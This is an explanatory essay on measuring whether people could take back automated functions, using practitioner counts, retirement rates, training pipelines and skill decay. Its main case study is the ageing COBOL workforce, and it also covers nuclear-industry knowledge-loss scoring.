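# Practitioner Counts and Skill Decay as Tests of Whether People Can Take Back an Automated Function

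## What the criterion measures and what "irreversible" means

A *delegated function* is a task that people once did and that a machine or AI system now does for them, such as balancing a power grid or holding an aircraft on course. People often still have a duty to step in when the machine fails. Whether they still can becomes a practical question when a supplier goes bankrupt, an attack takes systems offline or operators stop trusting the machine. Operators then need to know how many people could do the work if they withdrew the automation the next day, and how long it would take to have enough of them.

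One way to judge whether people can take back an automated function is to count those who can still do it, look at their ages and at the trainees who could replace them, and measure how fast the skill fades without use. The function would count as lost once these figures fell below some level. The same question arises for airline pilots, workers in traditional crafts, and programmers of COBOL, a business computing language from 1959.

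Writing about industrial process control in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that automation removes the practice a human backup needs to stay ready. An experienced operator can change a setting by hand with few adjustments and bring the plant smoothly to the new level, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Because fine control fades with disuse, an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may have become a beginner again. Diagnosis suffers too, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

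Bainbridge added that the people who monitored the automated plants of her day had once run them by hand and were "riding on" those skills, which their successors could not be expected to have. The loss of a skill through lack of use is now called *deskilling*, and a learner's failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the practice work is called *never-skilling*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend both worries to people who supervise AI agents, and warn that some users may never build the foundations that expert supervision requires. Bainbridge's argument explains why a plant can look safe for about one working generation after automation, but it gives no rate at which skills fade and no minimum number of operators.

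### Four measures

The first measure is headcount, the number of practitioners. A *practitioner* is a person who can perform the function to the required standard without the automation; a licence or a job title is not enough. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, distinguishes knowing the steps of a task from knowing how to do it. A novice cook may have memorised every step of a difficult recipe and still be unable to prepare it under time pressure. For motor skills, Tatel therefore accepts only performance of the task as evidence, not a recited procedure or a multiple-choice test. The same rule suits mental work, which can be tested by having people do the task unaided.

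Age profile helps forecast the *exit rate*, the share of practitioners who retire, die or leave the work each year. *Training throughput* is the number of new people who reach independent competence each year, which may be far below the number who enrol. Skill decay is how quickly someone who has stopped practising falls below the standard. Few organisations test for it, so many rely on *recency*, how recently and how often a practitioner has performed the task by hand.

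An invented example shows why none of these measures is enough alone. Two regions let software balance their power grids, and each would need 40 controllers to do it by hand. The northern region has 200 licence holders with an average age of 42, and its college licenses 15 more each year. Hardly any of the 200 have balanced the grid by hand in the past five years, and when the region tests them with the software switched off, 30 pass. The region has five times as many licence holders as it needs but is ten practitioners short. The college's 15 graduates do not count towards training throughput if they have only learned to supervise the software.

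The southern region has 60 controllers, who all practise every week and pass their tests. It has taken on no trainees for years, and a tenth of its controllers leave each year, so 39 will remain after four years. If a newcomer takes five years to become competent, a class that starts today will finish when about 35 are left. The region is therefore already too late to avoid a gap, which nobody could have detected from the headcount or the test results.

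The headcount excludes the *latent reserve*, which consists of retired people, former practitioners and people with related skills who could perform the function after some refresher training. Most of the northern licence holders probably belong there. Military reservists are the best-known real case. They train, return to civilian life and seldom practise, and Tatel describes the amount of refresher training they need before activation as an enduring question for the army. An estimate of the reserve is useful only if it includes how long the reserve takes to call up.

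### Two meanings of "half-life"

Writers often express skill decay as a half-life, a term with two separate uses. The *retention half-life* is the time without practice in which people lose half of some measure of skill. The broadest estimate comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a motor component. People who did not use a skill lost half of their gains from training in about 6.5 months where studies scored accuracy, 13 months where they scored speed, and 11 months where they scored a mixture.

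The half-life here is the time it takes for the average gain from training to fall by half. The pass rate on a test can fall much further over the same period, because a modest drop in the average may push most of a group below the pass mark. Tatel cites a study of medical students in which only 5% could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. A retention half-life therefore means little without a stated measure.

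The *obsolescence half-life* is the time after which half of what a person knows has lost its use in the job market. The economist Fritz Machlup usually gets the credit for the phrase "half-life of knowledge", in 1962. Around then, Time magazine reported an estimate that half of what new engineering graduates knew would be obsolete in about ten years, by 1973. A later trade article, ERE's *Let's not obsess about disappearing skills*, traces the idea to a paper of May 1969, in which a professor at the Philadelphia College of Textiles and Science tracked how quickly course names changed in five engineering programmes. The article is wrong about the origin, since Time's estimate is older, but its criticism of the professor's method holds, because course names reflect what colleges choose to teach and don't measure what an engineer has forgotten.

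Writers first applied the term "half-life" to knowledge and later to skills. In TD Magazine's interview *John Seely Brown* (2013), Brown, a former chief scientist of Xerox, put the half-life of a skill at about five years. He meant that skills go out of date, and he offered no data. The consulting firm BCG has since given an average of less than five years, and half that in some technical fields. *Capability decay*, from the recruitment company Blue Arrow, instead presents the five years as a period of forgetting, in which people who do not practise a skill can expect to lose at least half of it. Judging by the meta-analysis, an employer who scheduled refresher courses on that basis would wait roughly five to nine times too long.

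Labour economists have distinguished the two for longer. *The economics of skills obsolescence* (De Grip and Van Loo, 2002) lists atrophy and wear as causes of skill loss alongside technological change and organisational forgetting. *Preventing skill obsolescence* (2012), a briefing by Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, calls the deterioration of skills "physical" obsolescence and the loss of demand for them "economic" obsolescence. Cedefop's pilot survey covered workers aged 30 to 55 in Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Finland. About 16% believed that new technology or reorganisation had made their skills outdated in the past two years, while 18 to 20% felt less able to handle the knowledge side of their jobs than two years earlier. These are self-assessments, not test results, but a worker can have one problem without the other.

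Employers stop paying for a skill soon after a machine takes over the function, so the skill's obsolescence half-life may be very short even while thousands of people still remember well how to do the work. Only the retention half-life bears on whether people could take the function back.

### Slow recovery and impossible recovery

If the count is too low, the mildest case is that the function is lost but enough people once had the skill and can return to standard with weeks or months of practice. Whether that is good enough depends on how suddenly they are needed. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people retain from what they relearn during the retest itself, and the same caution applies to operators. A controller who needs a day at the desk to recover the skill is a poor reserve for a sudden failure, even if that is soon enough for a planned changeover.

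In a worse case, people lose the function but slowly rebuild it. The former practitioners are too few or too long out of practice, so new people have to learn from the beginning, which may take years. But they still have some competent teachers, or good records and working equipment.

*Irreversible loss* is a state in which no feasible training effort can restore the function to the required level within the time available. Whether a loss is irreversible therefore depends on the level required, the time available and the effort that is feasible. If a region must restore manual control within two weeks and has nobody who can do it, the loss is irreversible for that purpose. With ten years, the same region might rebuild the function using manuals and foreign instructors. A claim that a loss is irreversible is incomplete unless it states a deadline and a standard.

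Recovery often goes from slow towards impossible when tacit knowledge is lost or too few people remain to teach the skill. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people pass on through practice and demonstration because documents do not fully capture it, so it can disappear with the last person who has it even if the manuals survive. The *minimum teaching population* is the number of competent people below which a skill is lost faster than it can be passed on. A trade with six masters who are all busy with paid work may be below that number long before the last of them dies.

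Hysteresis underlies both, meaning that undoing a change takes more than removing its cause. A village school that closes when it drops below 20 pupils does not reopen when the twentieth child moves back, because by then the teacher has left and the council has sold the building. Likewise, withdrawing a machine restores demand for a skill, but not the instructors, the courses or the young people who chose other careers. Hysteresis alone does not make a loss irreversible, however, since a large enough effort can reopen a school.

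Some of the literature on AI blurs the distinction between slow recovery and irreversible loss. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) built a mathematical model in which people learn by practising, forget by delegating, and learn more slowly the less skill they have left. People whose skill is close to zero have almost nothing to build on when the AI is switched off. The subtitle uses the phrase "irreversible dependency", but the text describes recovery as technically possible and extremely slow. Recovery takes about a hundred times the model's ordinary learning time because Park and colleagues set the constant for relearning from nothing at 0.01, a value they did not measure in people who had lost a skill. The model therefore describes slow rebuilding, which would count as irreversible only if the skill had to be recovered by a deadline.

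*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) uses the word "irreversible" more carefully. It describes a loop in which delegation to AI and weakening attention feed each other, but states that the loop is not "irreversible in principle", citing an experiment in which people's attention partly recovered after they cut back their digital activity. The experiment offers some reassurance about attention but less about a trade, where recovery may depend on finding a living teacher.

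### Why writers on AI want a number

Interest in such measures now extends beyond single plants and professions to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed human work to run. If AI removes that dependence step by step, people could permanently lose their influence even if no machine ever seizes power. The paper therefore calls for metrics of human influence. It suggests tracking AI's share of national output alongside labour's share, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. It also lists as an open question which thresholds or tipping points would critically compromise human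 influence.

Most of these metrics track who does the work or makes the decisions today. Practitioner counts would add how many people could still take over from the AI. Two countries might hand the same share of their administration to AI and could look identical on the proposed economic indicators, even if one has thousands of officials who regularly do the work by hand and the other has none.

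Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying to develop a skill once they expect a machine to take it over. If they are right, training throughput falls before automation arrives and well before headcount falls, which would make it the earliest warning among the four measures.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closest to naming the line with its "reversibility threshold", the point beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer reverse the erosion of human capacity. Capacity here means an institution's ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend. Past the threshold, an institution could in theory rebuild its expertise, but the rebuilding would compete for funds with AI systems that already do the job well, so a rational institution would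 not pay for it.

Sahoo's simulations reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years under baseline assumptions, 8 to 12 if capacity erodes fast and 40 to 50 if it erodes slowly. They don't tie the threshold to a headcount or level of capacity. Sahoo expects it to vary with the growth of AI capability, the depth of delegation and the spread of the losses, and leaves open what its value would be for real institutions. Without a headcount or capacity level, the forecast dates are hard to use, because an observer in year 15 would not know what to look for. Of the warning signs Sahoo lists, the closest to a practitioner measure is the median tenure of policy experts in preventive work, which shows how long people stay but not whether enough of them can do the job.

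A similar gap appears in individuals. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that unaided performance holds up fairly well until accumulated delegation reaches a "surrender threshold", then deteriorates sharply. The paper is theoretical and acknowledges that the threshold still needs measurable markers. To look for them, it suggests following matched groups with and without AI assistance over time and periodically having everyone work unaided. If the prediction is right, individuals' performance would drop suddenly, but a group average could make the decline look gradual.

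## Counting practitioners: COBOL programmers

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) dates from 1959 and was the first high-level programming language to spread widely in business. It runs mostly on mainframes, the large central computers that banks and governments use to process routine transactions in bulk. In 2012 the Bank of New York Mellon had 112,500 COBOL programs with 343 million lines of code, according to *Brain drain*, an article from the trade paper Computerworld reprinted by IT World Canada. The US Department of Agriculture used COBOL to process $25 billion in farm loans and programmes, and many American states still ran their unemployment benefits on it when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

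COBOL has become the standard example of a vanishing workforce because few colleges still teach it, young programmers tend to prefer newer languages, and many of the people who wrote the old programs have retired. Machines took over work from people on the power grid and in the cockpit, but they began to take over the maintenance of COBOL programs only recently, with AI tools. COBOL's history is therefore mainly a test of whether anyone can count practitioners, and of how far to trust a forecast that they will run out.

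The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed the problem for a decade. For *Information Technology* (July 2025), it asked 24 agencies to name the three old computer systems they most needed to modernise, scored the resulting 69, and picked the 11 worst. These are between 23 and 60 years old. Eight use outdated languages, four have unsupported hardware or software, and seven have known security weaknesses. GAO names COBOL only for the two Treasury systems, which are 59 and 51 years old and also use assembly language (low-level code close to the processor's own instructions). GAO says that fewer and fewer people can support these languages, but gives no headcount. Only three of the 11 systems had a complete modernisation plan, and the oldest, at the Department of Defense, had none.

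A shortage of practitioners can also delay a system's replacement, because somebody has to explain what the old one does. Walsh (2023), GAO's director for information technology, told Congress in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain its COBOL systems. The Internal Revenue Service had too few staff who knew its older languages, which put the operation of its main tax systems at risk and slowed work on their replacement.

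### New Jersey's search in 2020

On 4 April 2020 the governor of New Jersey, Phil Murphy, said publicly that the state needed COBOL programmers. Its unemployment insurance system, parts of which were more than 40 years old, was strained by a surge in claims. *As Unemployment Claims Spike, New Jersey Seeks COBOL Coders*, in Government Technology, reported that the state had received about 9,000 claims in the week ending 14 March. Nearly 577,000 people applied in the next three weeks. Murphy said a later inquiry would have to ask "how did we get here where we literally needed COBOL programmers?" Two days after his appeal, he said many people had offered to help.

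A lack of COBOL programmers probably did not cause the delays. WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* noted that Murphy did not specify what the code was doing wrong. Bill Hinshaw, the founder of COBOL Cowboys, a firm that finds work for veteran programmers, was in contact with the state early in the crisis. In Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*, he said that the mainframe had processed every claim that reached it, but the website in front of it could not cope with the load. Hinshaw earns his living from COBOL and may have wanted to defend it, but he had nothing to gain by playing down a shortage. Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) also attributes the delays to the online forms, though Ad Hoc is a contractor that builds such forms for governments.

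Al Gillen, an analyst at the research firm IDC, had a different explanation. He told TechRepublic that mainframes can usually handle more volume if the owner pays for more processors, so the states probably needed COBOL work because the federal government had changed the benefit rules. Evermore (2023), in *New Jersey's Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance*, confirms that New Jersey had to set up three new federal programmes, one of which added $600 to every unemployment benefit. She describes the system as fragile and poorly documented, a "black box" in which any change could have unintended effects, and lists the scarcity of COBOL programmers as one of the difficulties.

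The state's existing staff did much of the repair work. Ten days after Murphy's appeal, the New Jersey Department of Labor and Workforce Development announced in *Labor Department Implements Customer-Service, Tech Improvements* (2020) that updated programming had cleared 166,000 claims, more than 60% of those waiting for an agent's review. By then the department had also paid the first $600 supplements to 258,062 people. It credited its own IT and unemployment insurance staff and the state's central IT office with reconfiguring the old systems.

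Ad Hoc wrote in July that New Jersey had hired no COBOL developers. The department had advertised four COBOL posts in May, but only permanent state employees could apply, so Ad Hoc may still be right that nobody came from outside. The *Notice of Job Vacancy* (2020) also required "extensive experience with State of NJ benefit payment systems", which hardly any of the volunteers could have had.

### Where the workforce figures come from

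US labour statistics do not separate COBOL programmers from other programmers. The available figures come from trade surveys and from companies that sell COBOL tools, training or staff, and only one of the well-known sets has a published method. Computerworld ran an online survey from 16 February to 1 March 2012, and IT World Canada reproduces most of the questions and answers. Computerworld reported that 357 IT professionals took part and that 46% of respondents already saw a shortage of COBOL programmers, while 50% put the average age of their COBOL staff at 45 or older, and 22% at 55 or older.

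The published tables differ from the article on two points. Only 131 people answered the questions about shortage and age, so the 46% is about 60 people. The 50% who put the average age between 45 and 55 do not include the 22%, so about 72% put it at 45 or older, and the article made the workforce look younger than its own data showed. Each answer also gives the average for one organisation, so a bank with several hundred COBOL programmers counts the same as a county office with two. The survey is reasonable evidence that many employers had an ageing COBOL staff in 2012, but it contains no estimate of how many COBOL programmers there were or how fast they were leaving.

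The most quoted figures are an average age of 58 and a retirement rate of 10% a year. Hypercubic's *COBOL developer retirement rate vs training pipeline*, a vendor's page, attributes them to Phil Teplitzky, a mainframe workforce researcher, in 2019. Fujitsu's *What's the future for COBOL?* (2020) credits the average age to IBM, and also dates the Computerworld survey to 2014. TechChannel's *Closing the COBOL Programming Skills Gap*, an article that promotes its authors' own 12-week COBOL course, gives both figures without a source. None of the three describes a sample or a method. Most of the experts the software company Red Hat consulted for *The COBOL Chronicles* put the average age at 53, and a five-year difference would change a retirement forecast considerably.

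Sources disagree on where the figure of 2 million COBOL developers worldwide came from, but by either account it is more than 25 years old. An anonymous contributor to Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021) traced it to a 1997 survey of 421 companies, all of which owned mainframes. DataPro, the research firm that ran the survey, scaled their answers up to the whole world. Gartner bought DataPro that year, so later writers credit Gartner, the better-known name. The critical blog Cobsolete describes the survey in much the same way but dates the 2 million to a study from 2000. Among other estimates, Coding Horror's *COBOL* gives "over a million" at the time of the language's fiftieth anniversary, and Hypercubic gives 800,000 to 2 million for the late 2010s.

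Cobsolete tries to update the number. If 5% of the 2 million retired each year, about 717,000 would have remained in 2020, and adding 15,000 recruits a year brings its estimate to roughly 1 million. It then assumes that 72% of them will retire over the next decade, which leaves about 430,000 in 2030 once new recruits are added. At the earlier rate of 5% a year, only 40% would leave in ten years, and the forecast would be about 720,000. Cobsolete does not explain the change in rate, though 72% equals the combined share of the two oldest age bands in Computerworld's survey.

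No one knows how many COBOL programmers the world needs, either. According to Planet Mainframe's *COBOL, the incessant number cruncher*, two recent estimates of the amount of COBOL in use are 250 billion and 800 billion lines.

### A shortage with a long history

People raised the same alarm in the late 1990s, when organisations had to fix old software that could not handle dates after 1999. The security expert Joseph Steinberg recalls warnings that qualified COBOL programmers were running out, and says employers brought some back from retirement to do the work. An early trade report, eWeek's *From the Dustbin, Cobol Rises*, described many COBOL programmers as "on the brink of retiring or dying". In *60*, the blogger Dr. Drang (2020) pointed out that if only retired and nearly retired people had known COBOL in 1999, employers in 2020 would have been recruiting people in their 80s and 90s.

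Arithmetic supports that doubt. A workforce that loses 10% of its members each year and gains nobody shrinks to 48% of its original size after seven years and to 12% after twenty. If there were 2 million COBOL programmers in 2000, about 240,000 would have been left in 2020 at that rate, far below even the lowest estimate for the late 2010s. Either at least one of the popular figures is wrong or new programmers kept joining. The exit rate could also have been lower in 2000, since a younger workforce retires more slowly.

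New COBOL programmers were still entering the field, mostly through employers. In Computerworld's survey, 55% of respondents had not hired a COBOL programmer recently, but 39% gave an average age for those they had hired in the past year, and about half of that 39% put the average below 45. IBM was supporting courses at more than 80 colleges and spoke of hundreds of graduates a year, and the consulting firm Accenture was retraining programmers who already knew other languages. State colleges in Michigan had cancelled COBOL classes because nobody enrolled, so a count based only on those colleges would have found no one being trained.

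In 2012, 18% of respondents outsourced COBOL maintenance and 12% outsourced development, often to other countries. When a bank moves this work abroad, the national headcount falls even though the work continues. TechChannel puts staff turnover among offshore COBOL contractors at 20% a year or more, again without a source. If that is right, a contractor could keep a team fully staffed while hardly anyone stayed long enough to learn the client's system.

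Some employers also reduced their need for COBOL. NYSE Euronext, which ran the New York Stock Exchange, replaced a million lines of COBOL that handled the processing after each trade, partly because it expected to lose the people who understood the code.

The current alarm may still be right even though earlier ones were premature. Employers could call on retired programmers in 1999, but only for a while. Hinshaw was 78 in 2020, so he was about 57 during the first alarm, and he will not be available for a third in 2040. The age figures are also consistent with a workforce that gained few recruits and mostly grew older together. Computerworld's answers imply an average age of about 50 in 2012, if everyone is counted at the middle of their age band. Seven years later the same people would have been about 57, close to the figure of 58 attributed to Teplitzky. This match is weak evidence because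 little is known about the second figure.

Fujitsu's May 2020 article predicted that in less than five years there would no longer be enough developers to maintain all the COBOL in existence. In July 2025, two months after that deadline, GAO found the Treasury still running its COBOL systems and still worried about staffing. The prediction may nonetheless have come true for some organisations without any visible breakdown, because systems can keep running for years after the people who could safely change them have gone. David Garza, whose firm Trinity Millennium Group converts old code, told Computerworld in 2012 about systems so tangled that their owners had forbidden programmers to touch them.

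Reports of a "shortage" often mean that an employer cannot hire at the salary it offers. Evermore points out that banks have far more money to spend on COBOL programmers than state benefit offices do. Saginaw County in Michigan had a COBOL post that stayed empty for two years, after eight years without a pay rise. The county had to bring back retired employees on contract, but its empty post is weak evidence of how many people in the country could have done the job.

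### Knowing the language and knowing the system

David Brown, who was responsible for the Bank of New York Mellon's COBOL programs, thought a programmer who knew Java, a newer language common in business software, could learn COBOL without great difficulty. He worried about the business rules inside the bank's own code, which took a newcomer a year or more to learn. He wanted to hire successors early enough to work alongside the people about to retire, but found the extra cost hard to justify to a company that had not yet had any problems.

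Much of what the retiring programmers know about a system is tacit. Over several decades, different people add exceptions to a program, for instance to follow a change in the law, often without recording why. A new programmer can read the line that applies the exception without knowing whether it is still needed or what else depends on it. At the Department of Agriculture, where farm law changes every year, the official in charge said the code had become harder to change because of its complexity and the loss of the people who wrote it.

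Garza gave the example of a client that had recently spent $1 million to have its COBOL programs analysed and their rules reconstructed. With the original programmers still present, he said, the work would have cost $200,000 and taken a tenth of the time. Garza sells this service and has an interest in making delay look expensive, but even on his figures the knowledge was recoverable, though recovering it was slow and expensive.

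A national headcount can miss such a case. An organisation may lose the last person who understands its payroll system even though the country has 100,000 COBOL programmers. Another may keep its system in good order with three people who know it well, even if almost nobody elsewhere knows COBOL.

### Who belongs in the count

Hypercubic notes that the estimates of 800,000 to 2 million mix full-time specialists with people who use COBOL occasionally. Some occasional users could probably take over a system after a few months, while others could make only small changes, such as correcting a report heading. None of the published totals comes from a test that distinguishes these two groups.

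New Jersey's vacancy notice shows how quickly a stricter definition reduces the count. Candidates had to know four mainframe technologies besides COBOL and have long experience with the state's benefit systems. State law also gives new employees one year to move to New Jersey, so a programmer who stayed in Poland would count towards a world total but could not fill the post. A government that wants to know whether it could maintain a system during a trade dispute or a war needs a count that excludes anyone abroad whose help could be cut off.

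The latent reserve is even harder to count. In April 2020, IBM and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, set up a forum to match programmers with agencies. TechRepublic's *IBM, Linux Foundation see great response from COBOL programmers* (2020) reported that nearly 1,300 people, from new students to veterans, had offered to volunteer or work for hire by 17 April, over 100 of them within an hour of the announcement. Hinshaw separately kept a roster of 350 IT veterans. Michigan Public (2020) reported on the roster and added that more COBOL programmers were retired than working in IT departments, but gave no source.

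These numbers show that many more people knew COBOL than the headlines implied, but not how many could have worked on a live benefits system that month. In the forum post *Retired but willing to help* (2020), a retired programmer from Pennsylvania rated his own COBOL as "Beginner/Intermediate due to time away". Another volunteer asked on 14 April, in *All these COBOL programmers!* (2020), whether anyone had heard from the government agencies. Volunteers appeared within hours, but an agency would still have had to check their skills, give them secure access and teach them its system.

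The retired employees whom the Social Security Administration brought back were a smaller but far better reserve, because they already knew its programs. An employer could estimate its own reserve by using pension records to list the former staff who worked on each system, then asking them every year whether they would return and how soon. The list would shrink as people died or lost touch, and that decline would be a more useful warning than any worldwide average age of COBOL programmers.

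### AI tools that read COBOL

By late 2023, states were looking to AI and other new technologies to ease the transition away from COBOL as their experts retired (Route Fifty, *Government runs on a 64-year-old language. Could AI help change that?*, 2023). In 2024 the Open Mainframe Project, a Linux Foundation group, announced Zorse, a project to train and evaluate language models on mainframe languages (Meanor, *Open Mainframe Project Redefines Developer Experience on the Mainframe with AI*, 2024). AI coding agents have improved greatly since then. Current ones can read an undocumented program, explain its rules in plain English, draft tests and translate the code into a newer language.

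This eases the most expensive part of the shortage. Garza's client paid mainly to find out what its own code did, and an AI model can do much of that reading quickly and cheaply. Newcomers can ask the model questions that they once had to save for a veteran. Translating a system into Java also gives the employer a larger pool to hire from, because many more people know Java than COBOL.

However, translating the code does not replace the lost knowledge. *COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered* (2018) describes a conversion that predates these tools. The new Java system did the same work as the old COBOL one, and testing that it did so was the most troublesome part. After the new system had been running for eight months, the team still had problems developing new features, passing on business knowledge and recruiting engineers. AI makes such a conversion cheaper, but somebody still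 has to judge whether an odd result is an error or is required by law.

The tools also weaken the case for training anyone to make that judgement. In 2012 Brown struggled to fund a year of overlap between a retiring programmer and a successor, and an employer with a capable AI system has even less reason to pay for it. A successor who asks the model at every step may never learn to trace the code alone, which is called never-skilling. Maintenance would then become a delegated function, and the number of people who could do it unaided may fall faster than retirement alone would cause. This is an inference from how the work changes, and no headcount supports it yet.

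An employer could use the same tools to become less dependent. It could have the AI document a system, then switch the AI off and ask its own staff to make realistic changes to a test copy within a week. The number who succeeded would be a better practitioner count for that system than any current figure. Employers may see little need for this test, because the usual signs of a shortage, such as unfilled posts and high fees for retired programmers, will fade as AI takes over the work.

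## Age profiles and training throughput

A headcount describes a single moment. Planners can forecast how it will change with a stock-and-flow model, in which practitioners are the stock and the people who join and leave are the flows. The model combines the headcount with the exit rate and training throughput, though for COBOL neither of the last two figures had a reliable source.

### The stock-and-flow model

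In its simplest form, next year's practitioners are this year's practitioners who stay, plus the newcomers who have reached competence:

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 − e) + T

N(t) is the number of practitioners in year t, e is the exit rate and T is training throughput. The headcount is at a steady state when as many people join as leave, which happens when N equals T / e.

Suppose a profession has 10,000 practitioners, loses 10% of them each year and gains 300 newly competent entrants. In the first year 1,000 people leave and 300 join, so the total drops to 9,300. The steady state is 300 / 0.1, or 3,000, and each year the headcount covers a tenth of the remaining distance to it:

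N(t) = 3,000 + 7,000 × 0.9^t

About 7,100 practitioners remain after five years. The headcount passes 5,000 after about 12 years and is still near 3,900 after 20.

The steady state does not depend on the starting headcount. A profession that started with 100,000 practitioners and had the same annual intake and exit rate would also end up at 3,000, only later. A profession of 10,000 would need 1,000 entrants a year to stay that size, and 500 to settle at 5,000. Lowering the exit rate would also help. If only 5% left each year, 300 entrants would sustain 6,000 practitioners. But an employer who persuades people to retire later lowers the exit rate only for a while, because they still leave eventually.

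Throughput depends on how many people started training years earlier. If training takes L years, throughput in year t is T(t) = c × E(t − L), where E is the number who enrol and c is the share of them who finish and take up the work. For example, if 1,000 people enrol, 60% finish and half of the finishers enter the profession, throughput is 300. Enrolment is usually easier to find than throughput, but in this example it is more than three times as high.

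The delay also means that a rise in enrolment helps only years later. Suppose the function needs at least 5,000 practitioners and training takes five years. In year 10, when the headcount is about 5,440, the profession trebles its enrolment. The headcount still falls below 5,000 in year 12 and stays there for three years, reaching about 4,600 in year 14. The first large class qualifies in year 15, adding 900 people and bringing the total back to just over 5,000.

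Running the model backwards from 5,000 shows that the profession should have acted at a headcount of about 6,400 if training takes five years, or about 8,700 if it takes ten. It reaches 8,700 in year 2, when it still has far more people than it needs. Even these figures assume enough teachers for a much larger class, which becomes less likely as the headcount falls.

### What an average age leaves out

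The model applies the same exit rate every year, but retirements come in waves if employers hired in waves. Take two workforces of 1,000 people, both with an average age of 45. In the first, ages run evenly from 25 to 65. In the second, everybody is between 40 and 50, because employers hired heavily for ten years and then stopped. If everyone retires at 65, nobody leaves earlier and nobody joins, the two shrink as follows:

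| Years from now | Even ages, 25 to 65 | All aged 40 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 625 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 500 | 500 |
| 25 | 375 | 0 |

A planner who measured the second workforce's exit rate at any time in the first 15 years would get zero, and the model would predict no decline. The age profile shows the problem from the start, because nobody is under 40.

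The two workforces also need different training programmes. The first can stay at 1,000 if 25 people become competent each year, which is enough to keep a small school open. The second needs no new people for 15 years and then 100 a year for a decade. By the time it needs them, the school may have closed and its instructors may have retired.

The average age of a workforce can fall even when half the workers leave. If half of a team is 64 and the other half is 30, the average age is 47. A year later the older half has retired and the average is 31. For the same reason, the average ages of 53 and 58 that people quote for COBOL programmers are weak evidence of how many will leave in any given year.

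### Scoring the risk that knowledge retires

The nuclear industry has worked on this problem for longer than most, because a plant runs for decades and depends on people who know its particular equipment. In the late 1990s, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, found that its nuclear staff were nearly 47 on average and retired at an average age of 55. TVA's *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006) reports that about 35% of the workforce retired over six years, and that another 35% would become eligible to retire within the next five. The first figure means that roughly 7% left each year through retirement alone.

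*Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006) describes in full a scoring method that TVA's nuclear division introduced in 2002. Each employee gets a retirement factor from 1 to 5, based on the date they expect to retire or on their age and length of service. Their manager then gives the post a position factor from 1 to 5, based on how hard the person would be to replace.

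| Factor | Expected retirement | Knowledge the post requires | Time to train a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | This fiscal year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented, with no replacement ready | 3 to 5 years |
| 4 | Third fiscal year | Critical, but partly documented or known elsewhere | 2 to 4 years |
| 3 | Fourth fiscal year | Important, and documented or known to colleagues | 1 to 2 years |
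| 2 | Fifth fiscal year | Covered by clear, current procedures, or not critical | Under a year |
| 1 | Sixth fiscal year or later | Common, and easy to hire | Little |

Multiplying the two gives a score of up to 25. A score of 20 or more calls for immediate action, including a replacement plan with due dates and time for the successor to shadow the person who is leaving. At 16 to 19, the employer should make a staffing plan, and at 10 to 15 it should consider its future recruitment and training needs.

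The scores make a long list of retirements manageable, but they allow too little time to train successors. A successor to the hardest post needs three to five years of training and experience, yet the post reaches a score of 20 only when its holder expects to retire in the third fiscal year. A year earlier it scores 15, two bands below the top. An employer that waited for the top band could lose the expert before the successor was ready.

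TVA then interviews the people with high scores about what they know. For example, it asks what they would tell a replacement if they had only one day left for the briefing. TVA rates each item of knowledge for importance, rarity and difficulty of recovery, and multiplies these ratings too. The difficulty rating comes closest to distinguishing slow recovery from impossible recovery, because it depends on whether records exist and how much lead time a transfer would need.

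Boyles lists remedies that include documentation, apprenticeships, hiring retirees as contractors, and a group under the heading "Engineer It Out", which includes smart tools and eliminating the task. These are good solutions for a plant manager who is losing an expert. But if a smart tool takes over the expert's work, the risk score falls because the employer no longer needs a human successor. A low score therefore does not show that people could take the function back.

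The method also depends on honest forecasts of when people will retire. The Tennessee Valley Authority inspector general's audit *Succession Planning* recommended that TVA teach employees why their self-reported retirement dates matter and put more emphasis on hiring people to develop for later vacancies.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, included TVA's process in a 2006 guide. The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) updated the guide and paired the assessment of individuals with an assessment of the whole organisation, which maps the competences the organisation needs and looks for any at risk. The 2017 update includes case studies from the Czech Republic, Russia, the United States, Ukraine and Bulgaria. In South Africa, Eskom's *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) still uses a position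 factor, an attrition factor and a total risk factor for each individual.

### Hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations

Retirement scores describe people who already have jobs, but the supply of successors depends on hiring. The most detailed evidence on hiring concerns young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those where a language model could do or speed up many of the tasks. Employment in these occupations is only a rough guide to training throughput because a new employee is a trainee, not yet a practitioner, though someone who never gets a first job is unlikely to become one.

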